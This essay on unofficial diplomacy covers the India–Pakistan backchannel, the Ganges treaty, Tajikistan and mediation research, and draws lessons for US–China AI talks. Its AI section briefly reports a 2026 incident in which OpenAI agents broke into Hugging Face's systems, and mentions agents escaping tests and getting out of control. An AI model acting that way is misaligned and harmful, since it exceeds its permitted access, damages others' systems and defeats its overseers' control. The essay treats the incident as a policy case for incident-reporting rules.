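Five years later Musharraf was president as well as army chief, and he had changed his mind. Militants had twice tried to kill him in late 2003. From 2004 to early 2007, Indian and Pakistani envoys held about two dozen meetings in hotels in Bangkok, Dubai and London. Pakistan sent Tariq Aziz, a tax official who had been at college with Musharraf. India sent Dixit, by then national security adviser, and after him Satinder Lambah, a career diplomat.

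They worked on a "non-paper", a text without names or signatures that either government could deny. Pakistan would not accept the Line of Control as the border, and India would not move it. Manmohan Singh's way out was to make the line matter less. Coll gives the main terms of the draft from early 2007:

- Kashmiris could travel and trade freely across the Line of Control.
- Each region of the old princely state would have some autonomy, with the details to follow.
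- Both countries would gradually withdraw troops, provided that violence declined.
- A "joint mechanism" of Kashmiris, Indians and Pakistanis would handle shared concerns such as water.

The governments might eventually have recognised the line as a border, and one participant thought the whole process would take ten to fifteen years. The hardest argument was over the joint mechanism. Pakistan wanted something close to shared government, while India feared for its sovereignty and wanted a much weaker body. Khurshid Kasuri, Pakistan's foreign minister at the time, recalled that the talks were so advanced that "we'd come to semicolons". But the wording of the mechanism was a matter of substance and might have caused trouble later.

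Pakistan's generals went along with this, according to Kasuri, after Musharraf called them to a series of meetings in Rawalpindi. Coll thinks they did so because India's economy was growing so much faster than Pakistan's that the army could not hope to keep up with India's forces for another twenty years. In 2006 infiltration of militants across the Line of Control fell almost to nothing, which Coll takes as proof that the army could stop it when it chose. Kasuri wanted the deal and may have overstated the generals' enthusiasm, and they were speaking in front of the man who controlled their promotions. But the fall in infiltration is evidence that the army changed what it did.

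Singh was to visit Pakistan in early 2007, when the leaders hoped to announce the principles. In March Musharraf dismissed Pakistan's chief justice, lawyers protested, and his popularity collapsed. His government asked India to postpone the visit so that he could regain support, but he never did. India also had regional elections that spring, and neither government had prepared its public for an agreement. A review in the Indian magazine Open suggests that the deal might have gone through if Singh had visited in October 2006, as first planned.

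It might not have lasted. Indian officials had asked Aziz whether the army was behind the plan, and he could only say that its chief was. By the summer of 2008, when Musharraf was close to leaving office, infiltration was rising again. That October, Indian officers showed charts of the increase to Mahmud Ali Durrani, the former Balusa Group member who was then Pakistan's national security adviser. He thought the charts were a bit one-sided but went home and asked the army's commanders to explain. The Mumbai attacks came the next month.

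Lambah kept the channel open until 2014. In his posthumous memoir, *In Pursuit of Peace* (2023), he says that almost all the progress came while Musharraf was both president and army chief, and that nothing moved under Zardari. The talks revived after Sharif returned to office in 2013, and Lambah writes that a draft was ready for signature by the end of Singh's term. This seems overstated, since Pakistan's envoy asked for a change at their last meeting.

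Narendra Modi's new government reviewed the file in 2014. Lambah heard that it needed no major change, and Modi considered appointing another envoy but dropped the idea. In April 2017 an official asked Lambah to visit Sharif. While preparing, Lambah read in the news that an Indian businessman had already gone as an emissary, and he refused to go for the same purpose. Modi had a parliamentary majority, which Singh never had, so weakness at home does not explain why he did not pursue the draft.

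General Zia-ul-Haq, who like Musharraf was both president and army chief, may have come close to a settlement earlier. Indian Defence Review's *Siachen* describes secret talks before he died in a plane crash in August 1988. Pakistan supposedly accepted a line north along the Saltoro heights and sent India a map showing it. According to ThePrint, when India followed up after Zia's death, Pakistan replied that it had no papers on the talks. Rajiv Gandhi told an American reporter in 1991 that he and Zia had been close to an agreement on Kashmir, but no Pakistani document has confirmed it.

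#### Dubai, 2021

The contacts before the ceasefire of February 2021 had a much smaller aim. That January, officers of the two countries' foreign intelligence services met in Dubai, hosted by the United Arab Emirates, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *Pakistani, Indian officials held talks in Dubai over Kashmir* (2021). On 25 February the two armies recommitted to a 2003 truce. The Emirati ambassador in Washington later confirmed on the record that his country had helped bring about the ceasefire (Daily Sabah, 2021).

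India was officially refusing to talk while terrorism continued, and Pakistan had downgraded relations over Kashmir's status, but both put those conditions aside when they wanted quiet on the Line of Control. The governments hoped to move on to a modest normalisation of relations over the following months, but that did not happen. "It's not a peace process," one person in New Delhi told Reuters, as quoted by Kashmir Observer. The conditions are real obstacles, but leaders can suspend them for something they want enough.

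### What the dialogues supplied

Of the envoys in these three cases, only Naik is known to have come from Track II, and he was Sharif's second choice. Musharraf's envoy was a friend, and India used its diplomats. The Dubai meeting was between serving intelligence officers.

The origins of the non-paper's ideas are harder to trace. They could have come from Neemrana's Kashmir paper or from the long unofficial discussion of travel across the Line of Control, but Coll's account doesn't credit any unofficial group, and Singh presented the idea of making borders irrelevant as his own. On Siachen, ideas mostly passed from officials to the unofficial dialogue, since the retired officers built their plan largely from what officials had drafted twenty years before.

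The dialogues therefore may have shaped some of what the governments discussed, but they had no visible influence on when the governments were ready to discuss it. Drafts can still save time. Open's reviewer thought new negotiators could take three weeks, instead of three years, to reach the point Lambah and Aziz had reached. But they would be starting from an official text, which is more useful than an unofficial one because both governments have already argued over its wording.

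### Can the explanation be wrong?

Blaming politics for a failure is easy after the fact, and such reasoning is often hard to test. USIP's *Toward a Kashmir Endgame* (2020), for example, argued that worsening violence after India's changes in Kashmir would bring the two governments to the negotiating table "sooner or later", where they could use the earlier formula again. It gave no date, so nothing that has happened since, including a war, can prove the forecast wrong.

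To be testable, the political explanation has to make predictions before the outcome is known. If interests and institutions decide the matter, removing a technical objection should not change the result. Siachen bears this out, since India's cabinet committee rejected the 2006 plan after the armies had settled authentication. If the governments had signed soon after that, it would have counted against the explanation.

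If politics explains the lack of agreements, then agreements should also follow changes in who governs and what the armies want, rather than new proposals. The improvement in relations after 2003 and the truce of 2021 fit this pattern. The last two nuclear agreements, on missile tests and on accidents, also date from the years when Musharraf and Singh were negotiating. Evidence against this explanation would be an unofficial proposal that drew the governments into serious talks when nothing else had changed, but no such case is known.

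Finally, if the politics ruled out agreement, even leaders on good terms would avoid limits on nuclear weapons as long as India's conventional lead and China's arsenal remained. In the best years, the envoys reportedly worked on Kashmir, Siachen and Sir Creek, but not on a cap on warheads or missiles. The full record is still secret, so this account could be wrong. The prediction would fail if papers showed that both leaders wanted a cap and lacked only a workable text, or if the two countries signed a real limit while China's arsenal was still growing.

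It is too strong to say that politics ruled out agreement on Kashmir, which was supposed to be the hardest subject. A prediction in 2003 that the Pakistani army would never permit talks on it would have been wrong within a year. The two governments went on to have a draft agreement, the army's cooperation and a planned visit. Theَ talks collapsed in good part because of a quarrel over a judge.

The explanation also fits poorly with the Ottawa group's 2011 proposal to retire the Hatf-1 and the Prithvi-1. Neither arsenal depended on these missiles, and India's Prithvi-1 was of little use against China, so neither the military imbalance nor India's rivalry with China can explain why the governments did nothing. A likelier reason is that they would have gained as little as they gave up. A prime minister would have taken the risk of making an agreement with the enemy and achieved only the retirement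 of two obsolete missiles.

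## What other unofficial dialogues show about cause and effect

The four explanations differ most on how India and Pakistan would have behaved since 1991 without the dialogues, which nobody can observe. If the dialogues displaced official talks, officials would otherwise have negotiated sooner or more seriously. If the dialogues kept contact alive or supplied ideas, crises without them would have been more dangerous or agreements even rarer. If politics ruled out limits on weapons, the two arsenals would look much as they do now.

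### Why one pair of countries is not enough

India and Pakistan are a single case, and comparing the years before and after the Neemrana dialogue began reveals little about its effect. The two countries agreed on four confidence-building measures just before it began, but at that time neither had declared a nuclear arsenal and the insurgency in Kashmir was new. Most of the unofficial meetings were private and the official files are closed, so historians also cannot compare what officials heard from retired colleagues with what they then proposed.

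Dialogues also tend to start where relations are worst. According to Shah, American officials were already considering an unofficial India–Pakistan dialogue in the last years of the Reagan administration, but it went ahead only after the crisis of 1990. The Clingendael Institute's *Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy* (2013) links unofficial dialogue in South Asia and the Middle East to official contact that is often tense or non-existent.

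Suppose organisers hold dialogues for ten hostile pairs of countries and none for ten friendlier pairs. Without dialogues, one hostile pair and five friendlier pairs would sign an agreement. The dialogues raise the number of hostile pairs that sign from one to two. A researcher who compared the groups would find two agreements among the pairs with dialogues and five among the pairs without, and might wrongly conclude that dialogues do harm.

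An opposite bias can make a dialogue look more useful than it was. RAND observes that unofficial channels may be hardest to set up when the parties most need them, so a dialogue may flourish because of the same thaw in relations that leads to an agreement. Comparing India and Pakistan with other cases shows what happened to similar dialogues where the politics were different, but it does not remove either bias.

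### India, Bangladesh and the Ganges

In 1975 India opened the Farakka Barrage, 11 miles upstream of Bangladesh, to divert water from the Ganges into the silting river that serves Calcutta's port. Bangladesh needs the same water in the dry season. Before the barrage opened, the flow at Farakka in the driest months was 55,000 to 65,000 cubic feet per second, according to *The Bangladesh-India Treaty on Sharing of the Ganges Waters* (Karim, 1998). At the height of the monsoon it often exceeded 2.5 million.

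In December 1996 the two governments signed a thirty-year treaty to share the river's dry-season flow. Each country is to get half when the flow is 70,000 cubic feet per second or less. ADB's *Treaty Between the Government of the People's Republic of Bangladesh* points out that the treaty divides the river's water but not its value and uses.

Supporters of unofficial dialogue can claim some credit for the Ganges treaty between India and Bangladesh. *Perspectives on South Asia* (Pai Panandiker and Behera, 2000) describes the South Asia Dialogues, which brought together prominent members of civil society from India, Bangladesh and three other countries between 1991 and 1997. I. K. Gujral, who had taken part in unofficial talks, became India's foreign minister in June 1996, and the two governments signed the treaty six months later. But Gujral had already been foreign minister in 1989 and 1990,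 so he did not need a dialogue to start his career or to learn about the Ganges.

Officials had also worked on the river for much longer than the unofficial groups. Indian and Pakistani experts first met about it in 1960, when Bangladesh was still part of Pakistan. In 1972 the prime ministers of India and Bangladesh set up a permanent Joint Rivers Commission but kept decisions about sharing the Ganges for themselves. Karim, a Bangladeshi diplomat, took this as a tacit admission that the problem was political. In 1975 the two sides agreed on a trial in which India diverted between 11,000 and 16,000 cubic feet per second. Several short-term sharing arrangements followed, so by the 1990s officials did not need outside advice on how to divide the river.

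Most accounts credit the treaty to changes of government. Outlook's *Towards A Watershed*, written when Gujral visited Dhaka in September 1996, found "an enormous fund of political will" in the two new governments. ISAS, a research institute in Singapore, says two of the main reasons were the new Bangladeshi prime minister Sheikh Hasina's close ties with the Indian establishment and Gujral's policy of generosity towards India's neighbours.

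According to Open's *Ganga Treaty*, Gujral persuaded Jyoti Basu, the chief minister of West Bengal, to win Hasina over, although Basu had no formal mandate to negotiate for India. The magazine calls this "informal diplomacy" and says it was possible because the central government was weak and depended on regional parties. But Basu governed the state where the barrage stands, so he could help deliver India's side of a bargain, which no retired official could do.

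Salman Haidar, India's foreign secretary at the time, reportedly thought that the solutions from the unofficial talks did not apply once officials began to negotiate. His view is not conclusive, because negotiators seldom give outsiders much credit, but it is consistent with his explanation of India's diplomacy in those years. In USIP's *A Framework for South Asian Peace and Security* (2006), he stressed that India was willing to do more for its smaller neighbours than it asked of them.

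The same Indian government also dealt with Pakistan, which allows an unusually close comparison. USIP's *Salman Haidar* credits it with agreements on hydroelectric power with Nepal and on water with Bangladesh, but with Pakistan it managed only ground rules for further talks. India had the same foreign minister and foreign secretary in its dealings with Bangladesh and Pakistan, and at least one unofficial forum, the South Asia Dialogues, had included people from both countries. But India's relationships with the two countries differed. It could be generous to Bangladesh, which was not a military rival.

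The Teesta, another river shared by India and Bangladesh, supports the same conclusion. In 2011 the two governments had an agreement on it ready to sign, but Mamata Banerjee, who then held Basu's old post as chief minister of West Bengal, refused to support it, and they never signed. Foreign donors have since paid for much dialogue about the region's rivers. In *A Little Less Conversation*, Hanasz examined these efforts, mainly a World Bank programme that brought officials and outsiders together, and concluded that dialogue alone could not build cooperation between countries that share a river. She also warned that failed dialogues may weaken governments' ability to manage the water, because people who lose faith in both official and unofficial talks start to work around the state. This is a mild form of displacement, although her example comes from the Mekong.

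The Ganges treaty is fairly strong evidence for the political explanation over the transfer of ideas. It is also a counterexample to any general rule that unofficial talks displace official ones. But water is an easier subject than weapons, because India and Bangladesh can measure the flow at the barrage and divide it in any proportion. India and Pakistan signed a water treaty of their own in 1960, long before they had any of these dialogues.

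The Ganges treaty expires in December 2026. ISAS's *Water Disputes, Security and Cooperation in South Asia* (2026) reports that the two governments have agreed to renew it, but according to ETV Bharat, they still have to reach an understanding before the deadline. Hasina is no longer in power, so the renewal will test how much the treaty depended on her.

### The Dartmouth method in Tajikistan

Neemrana and an unofficial dialogue in Central Asia both came out of the Dartmouth Conference, an American–Soviet series named after the college where it first met. Harold Saunders, a former US assistant secretary of state who had worked on the Camp David negotiations between Israel and Egypt, later helped run the conference. According to Shah, Neemrana grew out of regional seminars, modeled on Dartmouth, that Saunders moderated.

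In 1992 a Dartmouth working group on regional conflicts decided to try its method on the civil war that had just broken out in Tajikistan. The group began the Inter-Tajik Dialogue the following year, chaired alternately by Americans and Russians. Participants from the warring factions issued their first joint memorandum in March 1994, and official negotiations began in April.

| | Neemrana | Inter-Tajik Dialogue |
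|---|---|---|
| Began | 1991 | 1993 |
| Parties | Two states with nuclear programmes | Factions in a civil war |
| Official contact at the start | Foreign secretaries met regularly | No peace negotiations |
| Main subjects | Kashmir, nuclear questions, trade | How to end the war and share power |
| Outside powers | India refused mediation | The UN mediated; Russia and Iran pressed the two sides |
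| Official result | Talks broke down over Kashmir in 1994 | Peace agreement in June 1997 |

The one-month gap between the memorandum and the peace talks makes the dialogue look more influential than it was. Governments and rebels rarely arrange peace talks in a month, and UN and Russian diplomats had been working to bring the two sides together before the memorandum appeared. The memorandum may still have helped by showing that people from the two sides could agree on something. Observers generally consider the dialogue an important part of the peace process but are unsure how much it contributed.

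In May 1996 the participants wrote that the main obstacle to peace was the lack of an adequate understanding on how regions, parties and nationalities would share power. The settlement a year later promised the opposition 30 per cent of government posts. The idea of sharing power may have passed from the dialogue to the official negotiators, though anyone trying to end that war would have had to address it.

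The biggest difference from Neemrana was probably that the Tajik sides had more to lose by failing to agree. Tajiks were dying in a war that neither side seemed able to win, and both sides depended on foreign backers who wanted it to end. India and Pakistan could carry on much as before without an agreement. UN mediators could also use ideas from the Tajik dialogue, because they were looking for an agenda that both sides would accept. India would not accept a mediator in that role over Kashmir. And the Tajik factions had no foreign ministries in regular contact, so an unofficial meeting added more to their existing communication.

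The comparison gives some support to the idea that unofficial contact can prepare the way for official talks. It gives more support to the political explanation, because two dialogues with the same origins and a shared American organiser had very different results. That support is only moderate, because the two conflicts differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most.

When Washington and Moscow began limiting their nuclear forces in 1972, both governments already wanted limits and had their own negotiators working on them, so the limits cannot simply be credited to Dartmouth. The summer school for young Indians and Pakistanis was also modelled on a Cold War programme, which the American physicist Frank von Hippel ran for American and Soviet scientists in the 1980s. South Asia's organisers therefore borrowed their methods from a rivalry in which the two governments were already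 negotiating over their arsenals.

### The Middle East in the 1990s

Dialogues multiplied in the Middle East at the same time as in South Asia. RAND estimates that organisers there held about 100 events in the 1990s, with around 750 participants, some 200 of them from the military. Many people in both regions learned the basics of arms control from these dialogues.

In the same study, Kaye gives several reasons why the South Asian dialogues went further. India and Pakistan recognise each other and normally have diplomatic relations, whereas many Arab governments treated normal relations with Israel as taboo. Indians and Pakistanis have more in common culturally. South Asia has a stronger democratic tradition, and people could discuss nuclear weapons openly after the 1998 tests. Kaye also found that Arab governments were more ready to reconcile than their publics, while in South Asia the publics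 seemed more ready than the governments.

In one of Kaye's South Asian examples, Indian policymakers who had attended unofficial workshops took an idea from foreign participants and turned it into an Indian proposal for a body to monitor confidence-building measures. The Middle East dialogues had a more substantial result, since according to Kaye their ideas influenced parts of the 1994 peace treaty between Israel and Jordan.

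So the region with the less successful dialogues had the more important treaty. The likely reason is that Israel and Jordan wanted peace and were already negotiating officially, so their negotiators could use helpful wording from any source. This supports both the transfer and the politics explanations. It suggests that unofficial ideas can get into an agreement once two governments have decided to make one, but not that those ideas lead governments to make one.

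Neither South Asia nor the Middle East agreed to limit nuclear weapons. Kaye points out that India and Israel, the strongest states in their regions, did not see arms control as a vital interest. Both also preferred to start with confidence-building measures and leave their rivals' main concerns for later. So it is plausible that the dialogues failed to produce limits for the same political reason in both regions. But since both regions had many dialogues, the comparison cannot show what would have happened in either without them.

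Kaye's 2007 study, written before the Mumbai attacks, described a "nuclear restraint regime" developing between India and Pakistan, with many of its parts worked out in unofficial dialogues. But the two countries have announced no new nuclear measure since.

### Statistical studies of mediation

Political scientists have studied unofficial peacemaking across many conflicts, but mostly as mediation, in which an outsider helps the parties reach a settlement. Böhmelt (2010), in *The effectiveness of tracks of diplomacy strategies in third-party interventions*, compared official mediators, such as governments and international organisations, with unofficial ones, such as private individuals and non-governmental organisations. He presented this as the first such comparison to use a large number of cases.

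Official mediation tended to be the most effective. Böhmelt attributes this to governments' greater leverage and resources, which let them offer aid or threaten to withdraw it. He also found that official and unofficial mediators working together could achieve more than either alone.

Mediators do not choose their conflicts at random, so Böhmelt used a Heckman selection model, which has two linked equations. The first estimates how likely a conflict is to attract mediation. The second estimates how effective the mediation was, allowing for the possibility that something missing from the data affects both. For example, if mediators are drawn to wars that are harder to settle for reasons the data don't capture, the model is meant to correct for that.

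The correction depends on its assumptions, and ideally uses a factor that affects whether mediators get involved but not whether they succeed. Such factors are hard to find. Whether a conflict gets any mediator is also a separate question from whether that mediator is a foreign minister or a university professor. If unofficial mediators mostly take on disputes that governments have given up on, they will look less effective than they are.

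Böhmelt's finding on combined official and unofficial efforts is evidence against displacement, because the combination should have been less effective if unofficial work undermined official work. But it is weak evidence for India and Pakistan, because foreigners have convened and funded most of their dialogues but have seldom tried to mediate. Studies of mediation also usually measure whether a conflict ended or the parties reached a settlement, not whether two states limited their weapons decades later.

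In *Disaggregating Mediations* (2011), Böhmelt argued that groups of mediators become more effective as they grow, up to a point, and then become less effective. He also expected mediators who distrust one another to bring their quarrels into the mediation. His argument is about mediators working together on one dispute, so it applies only loosely to a dozen separate dialogues.

Bercovitch and Jackson's *Negotiation or Mediation* also found that the choice of method depends on the conflict. States tend to negotiate directly when a conflict is fairly simple, its intensity is low and the two sides are roughly equal. The India–Pakistan conflict meets none of these conditions. Comparing countries that negotiate directly with countries that rely on go-betweens therefore partly means comparing easy disputes with hard ones.

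Case studies often have the opposite problem of covering only successes. *Assessing the Contingency Model of Third-Party Intervention in Successful Cases of Prenegotiation* (2007) examines how unofficial methods, such as problem-solving workshops, can complement official mediation. Because all five of its cases are successes, it can show how unofficial work might have helped in them, but not how often similar work fails.

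Fey and Ramsay (2010) raise a more basic doubt about go-betweens. In their mathematical model, a mediator has only the information that the two sides provide. The sides could reach any mediated outcome by talking directly, because each has as much incentive to lie to the mediator as to its enemy. For example, India might want Pakistan to believe that India will retaliate for the next attack, whether or not it intends to. It would tell a mediator the same thing, and the mediator could not make the threat more believable.

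Fey and Ramsay tested the model against efforts to manage disputes between 1937 and 1985, and the results supported their hypothesis. This is some evidence against the claim that the dialogues mattered because they carried messages, especially since the Indian and Pakistani armies have a working hotline. But the model leaves out the political damage that leaders suffer for talking to an enemy, which is the main reason Indian and Pakistani governments have used retired officials. It also doesn't cover participants who bring new information or think of new proposals.

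Nobody seems to have compiled the data that would test the four explanations directly. A researcher would need a list of rival states with and without unofficial security dialogues, the dates of the meetings and any limits on weapons that followed. The list would omit secret talks from recent decades, and it would be short because there are very few pairs of nuclear-armed rivals.

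## What the record suggests for unofficial dialogues on AI

American and Chinese scientists have met unofficially for several years to discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), and in September 2026 their governments announced official talks on the same subject. India and Pakistan have held both unofficial and official talks on security for much longer. Any lessons for AI are inferred from this one pair of rivals, and some are weaker because AI differs from nuclear weapons.

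### Who is talking about AI

The best-known unofficial series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, began in October 2023. It brings together senior computer scientists from China and the West, who have included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed "red lines" under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or help people build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, they urged governments to prepare together for AI emergencies. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have discussed military AI since 2019 in a smaller group. This group resembles the India–Pakistan dialogues more closely because it includes former officials and officers.

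Other meetings are harder to classify. In November 2026 American party representatives, strategists and businesspeople went to Beijing for a dialogue between the two countries' political parties, which has met 15 times. According to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026), a Vietnamese report, the Chinese side included people from government departments as well as universities, which makes the dialogue closer to Track 1.5 than to Track II. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, received the Americans the next day and called for more cooperation on AI.

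The official talks started among trade negotiators. On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, met Chinese officials in New York and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. The talks left out American export controls on AI chips, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, as 秦 (2026), in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, reported. (Officials had held separate talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no regular series followed.)

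Later that week Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Donald Trump's preferred term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was to meet by November. The two governments also agreed on a channel for reporting incidents.

It is unclear whether the November session took place. On 8 October China's foreign ministry gave no date. On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would move forward in Shenzhen the following week, when Trump and Xi were to meet at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網) then said the two sides had confirmed a session for 27 November.

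In early December, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, in India's Free Press Journal, relayed a report that the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen, and neither government is known to have confirmed the session of 27 November. Officials could have met quietly, but both governments had publicised the September meeting, so a postponement seems more likely.

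A short delay would not mean much, because talks on AI could reasonably take as long to start as talks on tariffs did. Trump and Xi agreed in May to create a Board of Trade to negotiate tariff cuts, and it first met six months later, by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### Count what governments adopt

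The meetings between India and Pakistan would have given an observer reason for optimism in almost every year since 1991, but the list of measures the two countries adopted is much shorter than the list of meetings. Judged by adopted measures, the United States and China have made modest progress on AI.

| Step | What the governments have said | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear decisions | Joe Biden and Xi affirmed it in November 2024 | Any way to check |
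| AI dialogue | First session in September 2026 | Confirmation of a second |
| AI incident channel | Agreed in September 2026 | Which incidents count, who answers, what happens next |
| Human control of major military operations | Bessent says Trump and Xi agreed on it in November 2026 | A published text, definitions, any way to check |
| Memorandum on preventing military accidents (not specific to AI) | China disclosed it after the September summit | A final text |

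The understanding on military operations is the most ambitious item and has the least support. Bessent announced it on television the day after the Shenzhen meeting. He said both governments accepted that a person must take part in any decision to begin a major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included the understanding. China's own summary called for keeping AI under human control but did not mention limits on military systems, according to the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* from Centrum.cz. The same report asked whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve a whole operation. Under the second rule, an army could leave most of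 the choices to software.

Trump told an interviewer that he and Xi both wanted at least minimal safeguards on AI but "did not get into definitions", according to a Romanian account, *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

Government adoption is an incomplete measure of success for dialogues on AI, because a company can change how it tests or releases a model without waiting for a treaty. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, two of the leading American AI companies, both said in late 2026 that their firms had slowed internal development in recent months. If an unofficial dialogue persuaded firms in both countries to adopt the same test, that would be a real result, but an easily reversed one, since a company can drop a safeguard it finds too burdensome.

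### Look at what stopped first

In South Asia, attacks and wars usually stopped the official talks, and there was little sign that unofficial talks had displaced them. The order of events in AI also suggests that unofficial dialogues have not displaced official ones so far. The unofficial dialogues came first, in 2019 and 2023, and official contact grew afterwards, with the Geneva meeting in 2024 and the new dialogue in 2026.

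That order of events does not show that the scientists brought the governments together. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Bessent referred to the attack when he described the planned talks to CNBC, and it gave both governments a stronger reason to talk than any seminar could.

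The official dialogue could also become cover for inaction. Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). A government with that policy may find it convenient to have a dialogue on risks that seldom meets and decides nothing, and it does not need retired officials or professors for that. An observer who looks for displacement only in unofficial meetings could miss this.

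Unofficial groups could still contribute to delay if governments left the hard definitions to them indefinitely. Experts are better placed than trade negotiators to decide what counts as an AI incident, but ministers should not be able to use the experts' unfinished work to explain why the channel still has no rules in 2028.

### Arrange transfer before anyone needs it

Neither India nor Pakistan had a procedure for replying to unofficial proposals, so an idea's progress depended on whom its author happened to know. The organisers of AI dialogues should therefore find out early who would receive their work, which is not obvious. When a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about the first meeting of the new US–China AI dialogue mechanism, its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told him to ask the department in charge, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. Bessent and He lead the talks, so the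 relevant officials probably work on trade and finance, while scientists and former diplomats may have spent years getting to know people in other ministries.

Unofficial groups have an unusually clear task in the incident channel. In mid-November a financial news site pointed out that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). A few weeks later Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute on AI development strategy, urged the United States and China to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents each must report. He was speaking at a Hong Kong forum organised by universities in that city, Beijing and Singapore.

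An unofficial group could draft those definitions now and test them on the Hugging Face attack. Should a government report an agent that escapes from a test but harms nobody? Must it warn the other country if the only victim is a company at home? How long may it wait while the company investigates? According to OpenAI's account, published in August, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, but the company found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. A rule requiring notice within 24 hours would have failed if the clock started at the incident, but might have worked if it started at discovery.

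The Chinese participants in such discussions may have better access to government than Neemrana's members did. Gao Wen, another speaker in Hong Kong, runs a major laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy. That access may not give him influence, but he would not have to rely on old friendships to get a paper read.

Even when officials adopt an idea from an unofficial dialogue, it may be impossible to prove where they got it. American and Chinese experts had discussed military AI for five years before Biden and Xi affirmed human control of nuclear decisions, so the idea could have come from those talks. But the United States had already adopted that position in 2022, and its diplomats could have proposed it themselves. Historians have the same difficulty tracing the origins of India and Pakistan's 2005 agreement on missile tests. Organisers should date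 their drafts so that they can check whether their dialogue had influence and support any claim to credit.

### Expect warnings before limits

India and Pakistan agreed on hotlines and notice of missile tests but never on limits to their nuclear forces. The United States and China seem to be starting with similar measures on AI, which would not restrict what either country may build. In September Bessent described an emergency line and said he wanted to discuss protocols for agents that get out of control and for attacks by groups outside either government, according to 信報's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. In November he said the two sides expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported.

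Military contacts have followed the same pattern. In November the two defence establishments met in Washington to discuss crisis communication and in Shanghai to discuss avoiding unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) also reported that progress on the accident memorandum was slow because people within the US administration disagreed about it. If a text on preventing accidents is this difficult, a limit on military AI is unlikely to come soon.

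The understanding on human control would limit how weapons can be used, but neither side could easily verify it. Inspectors can count missiles, but they could not tell from seeing a person at a console whether that person really made the decision. India's proposed mutual pledge not to use nuclear weapons first would have been similarly hard to verify. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to settle which operations count as major. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on what machines recommend. He wants experts to work out concrete cases in which an AI error could start or widen a war, a suitable task for an unofficial group.

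South Asia also shows that governments may not use a hotline when they need it. India did not use the foreign secretaries' line in 2022 when it accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan. The two armies' hotline has a better record, probably because officers speak on it every week and know who will answer. An AI channel reserved for catastrophes could easily go unused too. It would be safer for the two sides to exchange routine reports of small incidents every month, or at least hold drills.

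Some narrow limits may be easier to discuss than a general slowdown. Gao rejected calls to slow AI as a whole, but said restrictions should apply to systems that could exceed their design limits or independently rewrite their own goals. Amodei has proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human help. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 set a red line against AI systems improving themselves without human approval. The three proposals differ, and Gao's could permit much that Amodei's would slow down, but they are close enough that an unofficial group could try to find wording acceptable to both.

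### Do not expect contact to change interests

The retired Indians and Pakistanis in these dialogues came to understand each other's positions well, but their governments' aims did not change. An equal cut in warheads would have hurt Pakistan more than India, however well the people discussing it got along.

A limit on AI raises a similar problem. China has reason to refuse a freeze at present levels because the United States would keep its lead, while the United States has reason to refuse a somewhat higher common ceiling because China could catch up. Bessent has said that American companies must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Gao told the Hong Kong forum that "development is paramount". Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said in December that Washington did not want to strangle China but did "insist on a favorable balance of power" in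 the region.

American policy has been consistent with these statements. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. The incident channel can still be honest, because a government can warn a rival about an accident while trying to stay ahead of that rival. Bessent said in New York that "our interests will not always coincide" and advised having "no illusions" about the differences.

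The political setting is better than South Asia's in one respect. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and planned a fourth meeting in December, whereas Indian and Pakistani leaders have had almost no official dialogue for a decade. But agreements that depend on two people are fragile. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, "As long as you and I are in charge ..." The Kashmir settlement of 2007 similarly depended on Pervez Musharraf, and it lapsed when he lost power. If an unofficial group has useful drafts, it should finish them while both leaders are in office.

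### How AI differs from the South Asian case

#### The people in the room

Neemrana's members had left government before they joined and could only try to persuade their successors. AI dialogues can include scientists who are still building the systems and employees who can change how their company tests them. These participants also know things that no ministry knows, so they can put what they discuss into practice more directly than the Ottawa group could, at least on technical questions.

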